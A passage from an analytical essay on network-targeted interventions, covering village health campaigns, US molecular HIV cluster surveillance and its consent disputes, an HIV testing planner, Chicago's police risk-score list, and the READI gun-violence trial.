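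A family could therefore reject a practice but could not stop the campaign from promoting it to their neighbours. This matters more in a social-network intervention than in a clinic, because the intervention works by changing what neighbours expect of each other. Shakya and colleagues predicted that villagers might at first disapprove of people who adopted a new practice, but that once enough people had adopted it, social pressure would push the rest to follow. That pressure is a burden on a family with reasons to refuse, and if the family gives in, a count of adopters includes them as a success.

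To check for this risk, the protocol called for a second map of each village's network, which would show whether adopters had formed their own clusters and left non-adopters isolated. The main article by Airoldi and Christakis reports uptake and spillovers but does not give the result of that check. The surveys created another risk because they also had villagers name people they disliked. *The Structure of Negative Social Ties in Rural Village Networks* reports 16,448 such answers in the 176 villages. Of the people who named nobody they disliked, 31.9% were disliked by someone else, and a leak could reveal this to them.

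The published comparisons of seeding methods mostly report average uptake, which can hide large differences between households. Airoldi and Christakis did find that better-educated households produced larger spillovers on the 33 measures that the visits affected. A planner that maximized uptake might therefore send health workers to those households first. Wealth could widen this gap. Shridhar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Network-cycle motif participation is associated with individual and collective wealth*, found that people in these villages tend to borrow from and lend to others of similar wealth, and that about three-quarters of those ties are also friendships. If health advice follows the same ties, advice given first to richer families may be slow to reach poor ones.

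Friend nomination also misses anyone whom nobody names. Such people are not rare in surveys of this kind. When Chin and colleagues reanalysed the Chinese insurance experiment, they found that 67 of the 150 villages had at least one seed whom no other villager had listed. A campaign could keep the cheap interviews and still include these people by filling some places at random.

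## Tracing HIV clusters in the United States against objections from people with HIV

American health departments look for places where HIV is spreading quickly by comparing the genetic sequences of patients' viruses, a practice called molecular HIV surveillance. They infer links between patients from a blood test that patients take as part of their treatment, whereas the researchers in Los Angeles and Honduras mapped networks by asking people to name their friends. Most patients don't know that their blood tests are used this way. Since 2018 the federal government has required health departments to do this surveillance as a condition of HIV funding. National organizations of people with HIV have campaigned against it for years.

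### How the rule flags a cluster

When people with HIV enter care, their doctors generally order a drug-resistance test, which reads part of the virus's genetic sequence to show which medicines will work. Laboratories also report the sequence to the health department. According to *Nationwide Implementation of HIV Molecular Cluster Detection* (France, Hallmark and colleagues, 2025), the department then removes names and other identifiers and uploads the sequences to Secure HIV-TRACE, an application that two universities developed for the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Departments use it to look for clusters about once a month. The CDC runs its own analysis of national data every quarter, which lets it find clusters that cross state lines.

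HIV mutates quickly, so nearly identical viruses in two people suggest that the virus has spread recently in their network. The software aligns a stretch of 1,497 genetic letters from each virus, compares every pair, and links two people if their viruses differ by at most 0.5%, or roughly seven letters. A cluster includes everyone connected through these links, so two people whose viruses differ by more than 0.5% can be in the same cluster if both are linked to a third person.

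The CDC's second threshold measures growth. Among people diagnosed in the past three years, it flags a cluster as a national priority if at least five members were diagnosed in the past 12 months, or at least three in areas with fewer than 200 diagnoses a year. France and colleagues explain that clusters with three recent diagnoses also have high transmission rates, but that using three as the threshold everywhere would give many health departments more priority clusters than they could respond to. The higher threshold therefore reflects how many clusters departments can handle as well as how fast the virus is spreading.

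This rule prioritizes clusters by recent growth. Its implied objective is fewer onward infections, and growth is a proxy for where a response would prevent the most. It is not a full optimizer, because it does not estimate how many infections each possible response would prevent or search for the best way to spend a budget. The proxy measures the size of the problem and not the effect of helping, which is also the weakness of ranking job seekers by their expected time out of work. A slower-growing cluster in a town with no clinic offering preventive medicine might benefit more from a response than a faster-growing one whose members already have good care.

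### What happens to people in a flagged cluster

The rule's output goes to a committee of health department staff. According to the CDC's 2024 *Cluster Detection and Response Guidance for Health Departments*, the committee should meet at least monthly to decide which clusters to investigate. Staff often compile a table with a row for each person, which can combine HIV records, notes from earlier interviews and records of other sexually transmitted infections. A cluster gets higher priority for factors such as high levels of virus, injection drug use, unstable housing and a history of incarceration among its members.

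Staff may then contact people in the cluster, ask about their sexual and drug-sharing partners, and tell those partners that they may have been exposed. They help people who have dropped out of treatment to return to it. They offer partners HIV tests and refer those without the virus to services such as syringe programmes or pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), medicine that prevents infection. The guidance gives an example cluster of 12 people, six of whom had no evidence that treatment was controlling their virus. Interviews covering eight of the 12 identified three partners, one of whom had undiagnosed HIV. A department may also change services for everyone in the area, for example by opening a testing site.

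The detected cluster is only part of the network where the virus is spreading. Health departments had sequences for 52% of people diagnosed in 2021–2023, up from 41% in 2016–2018. People who are undiagnosed or never had a resistance test can't appear in a molecular cluster, so those with the worst access to care are the hardest to find with the rule. France and colleagues cite a simulation in which the underlying networks were three to nine times as large as the detected clusters. Under the guidance, departments should therefore look beyond the cluster.

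### What critics say the objective omits

Most of the people who benefit from preventing infections don't yet have HIV, while the burdens of surveillance fall mainly on people who do. Some people with HIV also benefit, especially those who return to treatment, but an objective that counts only onward infections leaves out the burdens on them.

One of those harms is the loss of consent. In *Achieving Greater Transparency Regarding Molecular HIV Surveillance* (2025), Lumpkins, Geller and colleagues write that most people do not know that health departments will receive their virus's sequence. The Los Angeles County Department of Public Health's *HIV Molecular Detection & Response Q&A* tells patients that they can prevent this data collection by declining the resistance test, but that doing so could affect their treatment. By contrast, a homeless young person in Los Angeles who did not want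 to share Facebook data could simply stay out of the peer-leader study.

Critics also fear that the data could be used to prosecute people with HIV. KFF Health News' *Critics Worry Government Surveillance of HIV May Hurt More Than It Helps* reports that a former partner accused Robert Suttle in 2008 of not disclosing that he had HIV. Suttle pleaded guilty under a Louisiana law against "intentional exposure to AIDS virus", received a six-month prison sentence and had to register as a sex offender. He worries that molecular data could make someone look like the source of many other people's infections. In 2021 the CDC counted dozens of states with laws that criminalize exposure to HIV.

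Similar sequences do not show that one person infected another, since both may have acquired the virus from somebody else. But weak evidence could still harm a defendant, because many of these laws do not require prosecutors to prove any real risk of transmission. State officials share some of the concern. NASTAD, which represents the public health officials who run state HIV programmes, warned in *Cluster and Outbreak Detection and Response & Molecular HIV Surveillance* (2023) that new surveillance technologies might expose people to prosecution or immigration enforcement. Police have used network data for their own purposes, as the next section describes.

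The third omission is trust in care. Unlike the others, losing it could increase infections. Alvan Quamina, who directs an Atlanta health charity for Black gay men, told KFF Health News that the programme could have "a chilling effect on care engagement". If people avoid testing or treatment because they fear surveillance, more of them will pass the virus on, and the programme will do worse on its own objective. Lumpkins and colleagues cite a large survey of people with HIV or at higher risk of it. In hypothetical scenarios, respondents were less willing to take a resistance test if their clinician had not told them about the data sharing and they found out later. This suggests that secrecy could reduce testing, though answers to a hypothetical question may not predict what patients do.

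### The dispute from 2018 to 2023

The CDC began routine national cluster detection in 2016, after a large outbreak among people who inject drugs in Scott County, Indiana. At first it used HIV genetic sequences from 27 states and other jurisdictions. In 2018 it extended detection to all 59 HIV surveillance programmes it funded and required them to collect and report sequences. In 2019 the federal government made cluster response one of the four pillars of its plan to end the HIV epidemic.

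The advisory council that later reviewed the programme found that no organization led by people with HIV had taken part in planning the national rollout. By contrast, it noted, the CDC had spent several years consulting the communities most affected during an earlier dispute over whether states should record the names of people diagnosed with HIV. Opposition to molecular surveillance soon became public. Undark's *Advocates Challenge the CDC's New Effort to Track HIV Spread* (2021) describes activists taking over a conference stage and chanting "You can't end this without us" after the CDC's director, Robert Redfield, had presented the federal plan.

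Networks of people with HIV then called for a moratorium on all molecular surveillance until the government protected their privacy and autonomy. Their demand reached the Presidential Advisory Council on HIV/AIDS (PACHA), the highest federal advisory body on HIV policy, whose members include people with HIV, advocates and public health officials. The council held a two-day workshop in Atlanta in May 2022 and unanimously passed its *Molecular HIV Surveillance and Cluster Detection and Response Resolution* on 17 October 2022.

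The resolution acknowledged that molecular surveillance had helped officials find outbreaks and send resources to them, and it supported HIV surveillance in general. But it asked the CDC to let each area adapt the programme, from full use to a complete pause until safeguards were in place. It also called for opt-outs, plain-language notices to patients, and barriers to keep the data from police, courts and immigration authorities. Areas that used the method would need a community advisory board made up mostly of people with HIV. Some of the concerns behind the resolution were about the fair use of resources, including whether focusing on people in clusters could widen racial gaps in access to services.

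The resolution was not binding, as Molldrem, Smith and McClelland (2023) note in *Advancing Dialogue About Consent and Molecular HIV Surveillance in the United States*. The council's position matches placation on Arnstein's ladder, because its members could advise but officials kept the right to decide. However, the official agenda for the council's next meeting, *March PACHA Meeting in DC to Focus on EHE* (2023), announced that Harold Phillips, director of the White House Office of National AIDS Policy, would respond to the recommendations.

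The CDC mostly refused. According to PWN-USA's *#HIVResists April Monthly Policy Update* (2023), a newsletter from a national network of women with HIV, Phillips said that the CDC would not adopt the recommendations on informed consent and that his office did not support a pause while states improved their privacy protections. Every person with HIV who spoke in the public comment session then read out a statement revoking consent to the sharing of their health information. These statements had no practical effect because the programme had never depended on their consent.

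On 17 October 2023, the resolution's first anniversary, 110 organizations wrote to the CDC. *Networks of People Living with HIV Petition CDC to be Involved* (2023), from the Center for HIV Law and Policy (CHLP), a legal advocacy group, lists the signatories. They included national networks of people with HIV, but also the American Academy of HIV Medicine and large service providers such as the San Francisco AIDS Foundation. They demanded that the CDC meet and collaborate with people with HIV before issuing the next version of its policies. Naina Khanna, a leader of PWN-USA, said that "listening sessions are not enough".

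### What the 2024 guidance changed

The CDC published its revised guidance in 2024. The HIV Justice Network's *Updated CDC guidelines on Molecular HIV Surveillance do not go far enough*, summarizing a *New York Times* report, says the agency had met representatives of the activist coalition and claimed to have used their input. The table compares the main demands with the result.

| Demand | What the CDC did |
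|---|---|
| Let areas pause or decline molecular surveillance | Refused waivers, even for states that prosecute people over HIV |
| Let patients opt out, and strengthen informed consent | Kept surveillance without consent, but told departments to consider seeking consent before they share sequences with researchers |
| Notify patients in plain language | Encouraged public reports and more openness, without requiring anyone to tell each patient |
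| Keep data from police, courts and immigration authorities | Told departments not to release identifiable data for other purposes, except where the law requires it |
| Set up advisory boards with a majority of people with HIV | Told departments to consult community planning groups at least once a year, with no required majority |

The guidance also addresses the fear that better technology could one day identify who infected whom. It tells departments not to use sequences to infer the direction of transmission. They also should not store the raw output of newer sequencing machines, because the CDC sees no documented public health benefit that would justify the risk.

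The guidance's limits on disclosure are weaker than they appear, because the exception for legal requirements covers court orders, which activists fear most. The CDC holds records without names, and a federal assurance of confidentiality protects them. State and local departments hold the names, and the protection of those records depends on state law. The guidance urges departments to work with their lawyers and communities to strengthen that protection.

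After consultations in the District of Columbia showed how little people knew about HIV surveillance, health officials helped to secure a 2022 law that bars the use of the health department's identifying HIV data as evidence in any civil or criminal case without the person's written permission. Consultation had smaller effects elsewhere. In Seattle and the surrounding county, interviews with residents and providers led the health department to replace the word "surveillance" with "HIV tracing". Some departments decided, after hearing from their communities, not to share HIV sequences with outside researchers, even without names. Participation changed how some departments protect and describe the data, but the CDC still set the objective and the thresholds.

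### The CDC's reasons, and what an opt-out might cost

Alexandra Oster, who led the CDC's work on clusters, said the programme's benefits far exceed its risks. "We need to do it well," she told the *New York Times*. "But we need to keep doing it." She had earlier called molecular surveillance a core public health function. The CDC has tracked the genes of influenza and salmonella for decades, and public health agencies generally investigate infectious diseases without asking for consent. CHLP replies in *What Is Molecular HIV Surveillance?* (2024) that stigma makes HIV different. Lumpkins and colleagues add that some places criminalize having HIV or exposing someone to it, which is not true of many other infections that doctors must report.

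Public health practitioners also object that consent would take time and reduce the amount of data. Even a modest number of refusals could keep a health department from detecting many small clusters. Suppose ten people in one network receive a diagnosis in the same year, all their viruses are similar enough to link, and the department has a 52% chance of receiving each sequence. The chance that it receives at least the five it needs to flag the cluster is about 67%. If a fifth of patients opted out, the chance of receiving each sequence would fall to about 42%, and the chance of flagging the cluster to about 41%.

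That is a serious argument against an opt-out, but its strength depends on how many people would use one, which nobody has measured in practice. It does not justify leaving patients uninformed. Lumpkins and colleagues propose that clinicians give every patient a short standard explanation before the test, with no separate right to refuse the data sharing. Clinicians in a pilot survey agreed that they had a duty to tell patients and were willing to do it. If the scenario survey is right, this might increase testing. It would meet the demand for notice but not for consent. *Toward Consent in Molecular HIV Surveillance?* (2024), a study of critical stakeholders, likewise found strong support for a right to be informed but disagreement about consent.

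NASTAD had recommended waivers to let places opt out if prosecutors there could use the data. A waiver would protect people in the states with the harshest laws, but it would end cluster detection there, and 80% of the national clusters involved more than one jurisdiction. The CDC could have offered waivers that expired once a state passed a law like the District of Columbia's. Health officials would then have had a reason to press for such a law.

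### Evidence of benefit

Between 2018 and 2023 the CDC identified 404 national priority clusters, an average of 67 a year. The median cluster had seven people when the CDC first detected it. State and local departments reported 403 clusters of all kinds between 2020 and 2023, of which 298 were first detected through molecular analysis. The method finds clusters that officials would otherwise have missed or found later.

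The CDC's *Evidence That HIV Cluster and Outbreak Detection and Response Strengthens HIV Prevention* puts the average transmission rate in these clusters at 8 to 11 times the national rate, and above 30 times in some cases. The rule selects clusters for their recent growth, so these figures show that it finds rapid transmission, but they don't measure how many infections a response prevents.

Evidence that responding to clusters slows transmission is weaker. The CDC's summary lists many improvements after responses, including a 45% fall in diagnoses in the affected population in a Seattle outbreak and a fall from nearly ten diagnoses a month to less than one in Cabell County, West Virginia. But these are before-and-after comparisons, and an outbreak can slow on its own once the virus has reached most of the people at risk. Of the 69 clusters that the CDC found in 2018, only two still met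 the priority criteria at the end of 2023, which could reflect successful responses or the natural course of an outbreak. The 2018 clusters also kept growing after detection, from a median of 7 members to 17 by the end of 2023.

Not all of these responses resulted from molecular surveillance. According to the CDC's summary, health departments often detect outbreaks among people who inject drugs by other means, such as a rise in local diagnoses or a report from a clinic. San Antonio is a clearer example of what sequences can add. After a large molecular cluster appeared among Hispanic gay and bisexual men, the health department collected more data and found that PrEP was not reaching them. An alliance that included people with HIV helped raise the number of places offering PrEP from 4 to 25.

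State officials disagree about how useful the method is. Dawn Fukuda, who headed the HIV office in Massachusetts, told KFF Health News that it had shown her agency the full extent of a 2016 cluster and made the response more urgent. Samuel Burgess, her counterpart in Louisiana, said that it had detected very few clusters there, partly because the data arrived too late, and that officials already knew who was most at risk. In 2023 the median time from taking a sample to receiving the sequence was 34 days. PACHA had asked the CDC to measure the method's added benefit over traditional methods and its cost compared with other kinds of prevention. Counts of clusters are not enough to make these comparisons, because a department might prevent more infections by spending the same money on testing or PrEP.

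The CDC also cites research as showing strong public support. In the study with the clearest figure, 22 of 24 people with HIV or from communities with high rates of it supported molecular cluster detection. Such small samples can show why people hold their views but not how common those views are. The interviewers had to explain the programme to many participants, so the result suggests people may accept it once they learn about it. Oster has said that local organizations were more receptive than national advocacy groups. She may be right, but all the national networks of people with HIV had raised objections, and they have a better claim to represent people with HIV than 24 interviewees.

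By the time of the 2024 guidance, nobody had identified an American prosecution that used molecular surveillance data. The CDC had said the same in 2022, according to the American Academy of HIV Medicine (AAHIVM, 2022). Representatives of more than 40 state and county health departments told the *New York Times* that they knew of no data breaches. This record suggests that the risk has been low so far, but it is less reassuring about the future, because departments keep the data for years while laws and governments change. Carmel Shachar, a health law specialist at Harvard, pointed to the growing use of health data in prosecutions over abortion.

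### The programme in late 2026

Cluster detection and response continues, but the institutions behind it have become less stable. KFF's *What Do Federal Staffing Cuts and HHS Restructuring Mean* lists several CDC branches that the government eliminated in 2025, including one for behavioural and clinical surveillance and one for HIV research. The government had revoked some of the layoffs by June, but Healthbeat's *CDC staffing upheaval disrupts HIV projects and wastes money, researchers say* (2025) reported that returning staff did not know what they would be doing or for how long. The CDC's *Assurance of Confidentiality Statement* (2025), issued in July, still covered cluster investigations and named the Detection and Response Branch, which helps states with them. ABC News (2026) reported further cuts to CDC funding in some states in February, and said the administration had considered closing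 the CDC's whole HIV prevention division the year before.

*HIV Outbreak and Associated Hepatitis C Virus Infection* (Aung, Killion and colleagues, 2026) describes how the programme worked during an outbreak in Penobscot County, Maine. A state health worker noticed a rise in diagnoses among people who inject drugs and reported it in January 2024. A CDC analysis of the time and place of diagnoses confirmed the rise that June. Sequences took on a formal role in April 2025, when the state began counting people as part of the outbreak if their virus matched, even if they reported no drug use, homelessness or other listed risk.

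The broader definition could bring help to people officials would otherwise have overlooked. It could also link someone, on the basis of a blood test alone, to an outbreak in which 90% of patients were homeless. In this case, a CDC team also interviewed patients and their social contacts about the obstacles they faced. The team identified stigma, a shortage of housing and difficulty getting blood drawn, none of which it could have found by comparing HIV sequences. Local services had responded to the outbreak with HIV self-tests and long-acting PrEP injections.

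*From networks to narratives* (Saldana, 2026) presents a tool, developed with the community, for explaining HIV detection and response. Helping to write the explanation gives people more influence than only receiving it, but less than having a say in whether the programme should use their data.

### A planner for choosing whom to test next

Researchers have also begun to apply full optimization to HIV testing. *Adaptive Frontier Exploration on Graphs with Applications to Network-Based Disease Testing* (Choo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that chooses people to test one at a time from the contacts of people it has already selected. Each test yields a reward that depends on the result, and the planner maximizes the expected total, with later rewards counting for less. The team included Milind Tambe, whose group built the Los Angeles planners, and worked with partners at the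 World Health Organization and in South Africa.

The planner chooses whom to test partly by how the result would change the estimated risk for other people. Suppose a clinic has two tests left, and a positive result scores 1 on the first test and 0.9 on the second. Ana has a 30% chance of having HIV and no other known contacts. Ben has a 20% chance, and he has one further contact, who has a 60% chance if Ben is positive. Testing Ana and then Ben gives an expected score of 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.48. If the clinic tests Ben first, it can then test his contact if he is positive or Ana if he is not, for an expected score of 0.2 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.524. The planner therefore starts with Ben, although Ana is more likely to have HIV.

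Choo and colleagues proved that their method is optimal when the network has no loops. In simulations on real sexual networks, it found nearly all the people with HIV after testing half the population. Those simulations assume that the network is known and that everyone selected agrees to a test. In a real programme, people would have to name their sexual partners, and fear of prosecution or violence could stop them. An objective that rewards only positive results would also give no credit for starting someone on treatment or for offering PrEP to a person who tests negative. An agency could reward negative tests too, but it would still have to decide how much to reward them and whether to consult the people it planned to test.

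## Two uses of network risk scores for gun violence in Chicago

In 2013 the Chicago police began using network data from joint arrests to predict which residents would become homicide victims, and put names from the results on a file called the Strategic Subject List. In 2017 a partnership of charities and researchers began making a similar prediction from police records, but offered the men it identified a job and therapy through a programme called the Rapid Employment and Development Initiative, or READI Chicago.

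### From joint arrests to a list of 426 people

Shootings in Chicago are concentrated among people who know each other. *Changing the Street Dynamic*, by Papachristos and Kirk, cites research that traced 70% of the city's non-fatal shootings to a network containing less than 6% of its population. The police list applied this idea to individuals. The Illinois Institute of Technology built the model with federal funding. *Predictions put into practice*, by RAND researchers Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), explains how the first version worked.

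The model had only two inputs, a person's first-degree and second-degree links to homicide victims. A first-degree link meant that a past arrest partner later became a victim, and a second-degree link meant that someone arrested with one of the person's arrest partners later became a victim. The model counted these links over five years, with more weight on recent ones, and each extra link raised the estimated risk by more than the one before. For people with many links, the estimates reached thousands of times the general public's risk. Saunders and colleagues think the shape of the fitted curve probably produced these figures, and the modellers capped the score at "500+".

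Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old who had been arrested only for misdemeanours, seems to have been on the list because of a first-degree link. According to press reports quoted in MetaFilter's *Welcome to the Chicago Precrime Department* (2014), police had once arrested him and a childhood friend together on a marijuana charge, and the friend was shot dead in 2012. Anyone arrested with McDaniel but never with the friend would have had a second-degree link. The score estimated a person's risk of dying in a homicide, not of committing one, and did not take the person's own violence into account.

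Police headquarters planned to give each of the 22 districts the names of its 20 highest-scoring people, plus everyone who scored 500 or more. Staff then reviewed the names and left out some high scorers. The final list, dated 26 March 2013, had 426 people. About 96% were men, 77% were African American, and their average age at their last arrest was just under 23. They averaged almost 19 previous arrests.

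### What commanders did with the names

The department called the people on the list "persons of interest". District commanders had to act on the names and answer for their efforts at regular performance meetings, but headquarters gave them no specific instructions. It mainly advised them to use the city's existing gang programmes where possible.

The department had a prediction but no utility function that put a value on a visit, a referral or an arrest, so each commander had to supply one. Saunders and colleagues interviewed commanders or their deputies in every district and found that most had told officers to make contact with listed people at home or when they saw them in the street. In more than two-thirds of the 48 presentations that the researchers observed at performance meetings, nobody mentioned the list. Senior officers did sometimes offer guidance, including a suggestion to stop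 arresting listed people for minor offences and look for ways to detain them over the long term.

Only one district offered something designed to protect the people on the list. There, the commander or a deputy visited them or their families with a worker from a charity that coordinated services for former offenders. The visitors delivered a letter about the person's heightened risk of becoming a homicide victim. The researchers could not find out whether anyone received services as a result.

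### Fewer victims or more suspects

The department refused to choose people for the list at random, so Saunders and colleagues drew a comparison group from 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim but were not on the list. They weighted this group to resemble the listed people in age, race, arrests and other characteristics, which left an effective sample size of about 273. The listed people still had higher risk scores, and the analysis adjusted for that difference. The table compares the two groups over the following year. A ratio above 1 means the outcome was more likely for listed people.

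| Outcome | Estimated ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Victim of a homicide | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | 0.01 |
| Arrest for a homicide | 1.57 | 0.33 |
| Any of these | 1.18 | 0.58 |

The evaluation found no sign that the list protected anyone. After the list appeared, homicides across the city fell by about four per month, but the decline had begun before the list existed. The researchers found a similar fall when they repeated the analysis as if the list had appeared several months earlier.

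The increase in arrests for shootings is large but uncertain. It is based on nine listed people and five in the matched group, and the standard error implies a 95% interval from about 1.2 to 6.7. A simple adjustment for testing five outcomes would raise the p-value to about 0.07.

Saunders and colleagues thought it unlikely that the list had provoked more shootings, though the records lacked a shooting date for four of the nine people. Listed people were about 50% more likely to have a recorded street contact with police, but this accounted for almost none of the difference in arrests. The researchers favoured an explanation from the police themselves, that officers looked through the list for possible suspects after a shooting. John Hollywood, one of the three researchers, said that amid the city's other anti-crime efforts the programme "just got lost" until police needed to find suspects,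 according to Fortune (2016).

Solving shootings is a legitimate goal, and Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that the list may have improved justice by identifying more perpetrators. But nobody had tested it for that purpose. The score estimated a person's risk of death, which could be the same for a violent gang member and a gambler with dangerous friends. Commanders told the researchers that the list caused problems in the field because it did not separate people at risk from people who posed a threat.

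### Nearly 400,000 scores

The department kept changing the model. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) counts five versions of the Strategic Subject List and a sixth model, the Crime and Victimization Risk Model, which sorted people into tiers. The later models estimated a person's chance of becoming the victim or the offender in a shooting within 18 months. By the fifth version, the model no longer used joint arrests and instead used a person's own history, including age at latest arrest, weapons arrests and past injuries from shootings.

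It also scored far more people. Anyone arrested at least once in the previous four years received a score, and 399,412 people had one by July 2018. The model was supposed to find future victims as well as offenders, but it left out gunshot victims with no arrest record because the police had no identification number for them.

The inspector general found that the department used the scores for conflicting purposes. They helped decide who would receive a "custom notification", a visit meant to connect people with social services. They could also help select people for a programme that sought to detain, convict and imprison repeat offenders. Even the notification carried a threat, because recipients could face harsher charges if they were later arrested. Since the scores counted arrests even without a conviction, the city could end up punishing people for offences they had not committed.

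Officers often misunderstood the scores. About 16% of people with a score in the fifth version were confirmed gang members, but one commander put the share of members and associates at 95%, and an intelligence officer thought everyone with a score belonged to a gang. The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. Any sworn officer could see them, and from 2015 they appeared in arrest reports. Senior staff told the inspector general that no outside agency had access, but the sheriff's office, the mayor's office and the county prosecutors had received scores or tiers.

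Nobody evaluated versions two to five while the department was using them. When RAND published its study of the first version, the department replied that it was already using the fifth. The department ended the programme on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal funding ran out. It had not obtained a copy of the algorithm from the university that built it. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, welcomed the end of what it called secret databases and said the police should never have used them, given years of public criticism and a study that found them ineffective.

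### Whether a listed person could find out or object

A few people learned they were on the list because the police chose to tell them. Upturn, a group that studies technology and justice, described these notifications as a pilot. In the public records request *SSL Custom Notifications*, Martinez quotes the police order that governed them. Under that order, district intelligence officers discussed eligibility with commanders and then asked headquarters for a letter.

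McDaniel found out when a police commander visited him at home in the summer of 2013. According to Knight Science Journalism, she told him that he could be killed as his best friend had been, and warned him of serious consequences if he committed a crime. The visit was partly meant to protect him, but Techdirt's *How Predictive Policing Got A Chicago Man Shot Twice*, a summary of an investigation by *The Verge*, blames the police attention for making him a target of violence. One man's experience can't show how often this happened, but the evaluation measured only a year of outcomes for the whole group and could easily have missed harm to a few.

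The inspector general's advisory describes no procedure for correcting or appealing a score. A listed person could complain to the police or a newspaper, but nobody with authority had to respond. Saunders and colleagues note that judges review a prosecution before any punishment, but that no court had reviewed the use of predictions to choose people for extra police scrutiny.

Journalists had more success, but they had to sue. Nonprofit Quarterly reports that the *Chicago Sun-Times* and three journalists sued under the state's public records law for the algorithm behind the list. In 2017 the city released a version of the data without names, which let outsiders study the scores, but people still could not look up their own. Secrecy also made criticism less accurate. An online guide to police technology by redshiftzero repeats a concern that the sixth model penalized people for who they had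 been arrested with. The first version did this, but the inputs that the inspector general lists for the sixth do not include it.

### A similar prediction with a different goal

READI was a response to a 60% rise in Chicago's homicide rate between 2015 and 2016. Heartland Alliance, an anti-poverty charity, ran it with seven outreach and employment organizations in five of the city's most violent neighbourhoods. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) reports the trial.

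Men reached the programme by three routes. First, an algorithm used police records of arrests and victimizations to estimate each man's chance of being the victim of a violent gun crime, or of being arrested for one, in the next 18 months. The programme took the eligible men with the highest scores. Second, outreach workers referred men they knew or knew of and thought were at highest risk. The third route, which started last and remained small, was for men who were leaving jail or prison or were on parole.

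The algorithm predicted almost the same outcome as the later police models, over the same 18-month period. But READI used its predictions to offer men up to 18 months of subsidized work, starting at the minimum wage, and group sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy three mornings a week. There they practised noticing the quick, angry or fearful thoughts that can lead to violence and choosing another response. They received a $25 gift card for each session.

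This difference in goal changes how much a wrong prediction matters. Three of the 426 people on the 2013 list became homicide victims in the following year, so even a perfect intervention would have had to reach 142 of them, on average, to prevent one death. If the intervention is a job offer, the other 141 lose nothing and may gain a lot, but if it is long-term detention, they lose their freedom although they would have survived anyway. Saunders and colleagues also point out that false alarms become a serious problem once the response is invasive. Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, see legal, ethical and practical barriers to using such predictions for law enforcement. For social services, they calculate that predictions for the 500 people at highest risk are accurate enough to justify spending up to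 $123,500 on each, if the service would halve the risk of being shot.

Neither READI nor the police asked men for permission before scoring them. But men could turn down READI's offer, and 45% of those who received one never started. That 45% includes some men who had not refused but whom outreach workers could not find.

### The trial's main result and the choice of weights

Between August 2017 and March 2020, the researchers randomly assigned 2,456 men either to an offer from READI or to a control group that could look for other services. Each man had about an even chance of an offer. They had planned to enrol 3,000 men, but the pandemic ended recruitment early and interrupted the work for men already in the programme.

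They chose the main outcome in advance. It was an index of serious violence over 20 months that averaged three measures, each in standard deviations:

Index = (shooting and homicide victimizations + shooting and homicide arrests + other serious violent-crime arrests) / 3

READI had no detectable effect on this index. Men offered the program scored 0.027 standard deviations lower than the control group. Dividing that difference by the 55% who started gives an estimated reduction of 0.049 standard deviations for those who took part, with a p-value of 0.26. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Rapid Employment and Development Initiative (READI)*, from Arnold Ventures, which helped fund the research, also reports no significant effect on serious violent crime overall.

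The separate measures moved in different directions. The p-values here allow for testing three outcomes.

| Measure | Change among participants | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting and homicide victimizations | 12% fewer | 0.8 |
| Shooting and homicide arrests | 65% fewer | 0.13 |
| Other serious violent-crime arrests | 11% more | 0.7 |

Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 2.2 per 100 participants. This drop would be borderline significant if it were the only result tested (p = 0.05), but it is only suggestive after the adjustment for multiple tests.

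Bhatt and colleagues gave the three measures equal weights partly for statistical reasons. They included crimes such as robbery because they worried that shootings alone would be too rare to reveal an effect. They had also planned to group all arrests together, but separated the shooting and homicide arrests after seeing how high the men's risk was. This hardly changed the overall result. Few people would say that a robbery matters as much as a killing, and the researchers had also planned an analysis that weighted each crime by its estimated cost to society. It found savings of between $182,000 and $916,000 per participant (p = 0.03 for the lower figure), against a programme cost of about $52,000. The conclusion about READI therefore depends on how an evaluator values different harms. The savings are uncertain because they depend heavily on a small number of shootings and homicides.

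Arrests are also a poor proxy for violence. In 2016, Chicago police made an arrest in 26% of homicides and only 5% of non-fatal shootings. Bhatt and colleagues assume that READI did not change a man's chance of arrest for a given crime. That assumption would fail for the police list if officers searched it for suspects. More arrests of listed people could reflect better detective work rather than more violence, so a rise in arrests under the list and a fall under READI would not show that the two programs had opposite effects on violence.

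### What outreach workers knew

The results differed by referral route (p = 0.03). Among men referred by outreach workers, participants had 79% fewer shooting and homicide arrests (adjusted p = 0.03) and 43% fewer victimizations (adjusted p = 0.08). The paper's abstract describes both declines as statistically significant after adjustment, but the decline in victimizations is significant only at the 10% level. No result for the other routes was close to significant. Only 37% of the men chosen by the algorithm started READI, compared with 78% of outreach referrals, so the estimates for them are imprecise and do not show that the program failed them.

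Outreach workers knew things the police data did not contain. The men they referred had an average predicted risk of 9%, compared with 14% for the men the algorithm chose, yet in the control group both sets were later involved in gun violence at similar rates. Someone who works on a block every day may hear about a new dispute long before it leads to an arrest.

They were less successful at picking the men whom READI would help. The declines in violence occurred among outreach referrals whose predicted risk was above the median, but three-quarters of outreach referrals had lower predicted risk or too little recent police contact for a score. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the algorithm and the outreach workers did better together than either did alone.

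The researchers planned to compare the routes but said beforehand that any differences would be exploratory, and splitting each route by predicted risk makes the groups even smaller. Other explanations are also possible. Outreach workers may have found other help for lower-risk men in the control group, which would hide a real benefit, or built better relationships with men they had chosen themselves. An agency should test the combination again before it drops either lower-risk men or the algorithm's referrals.

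### Whether outreach workers speak for the community

READI asked outreach workers to find the men at highest risk, but staff also screened for "readiness". They passed over men who were still intent on retaliating, who feared for their safety if they left their block, or who would not attend sober. Some of those men may have been in the greatest danger. As a practical response to limited places, the workers had in effect added an objective that no resident had voted for, which was to fill places with men likely to attend. This could conflict with the programme's aim of reaching the men at highest risk.

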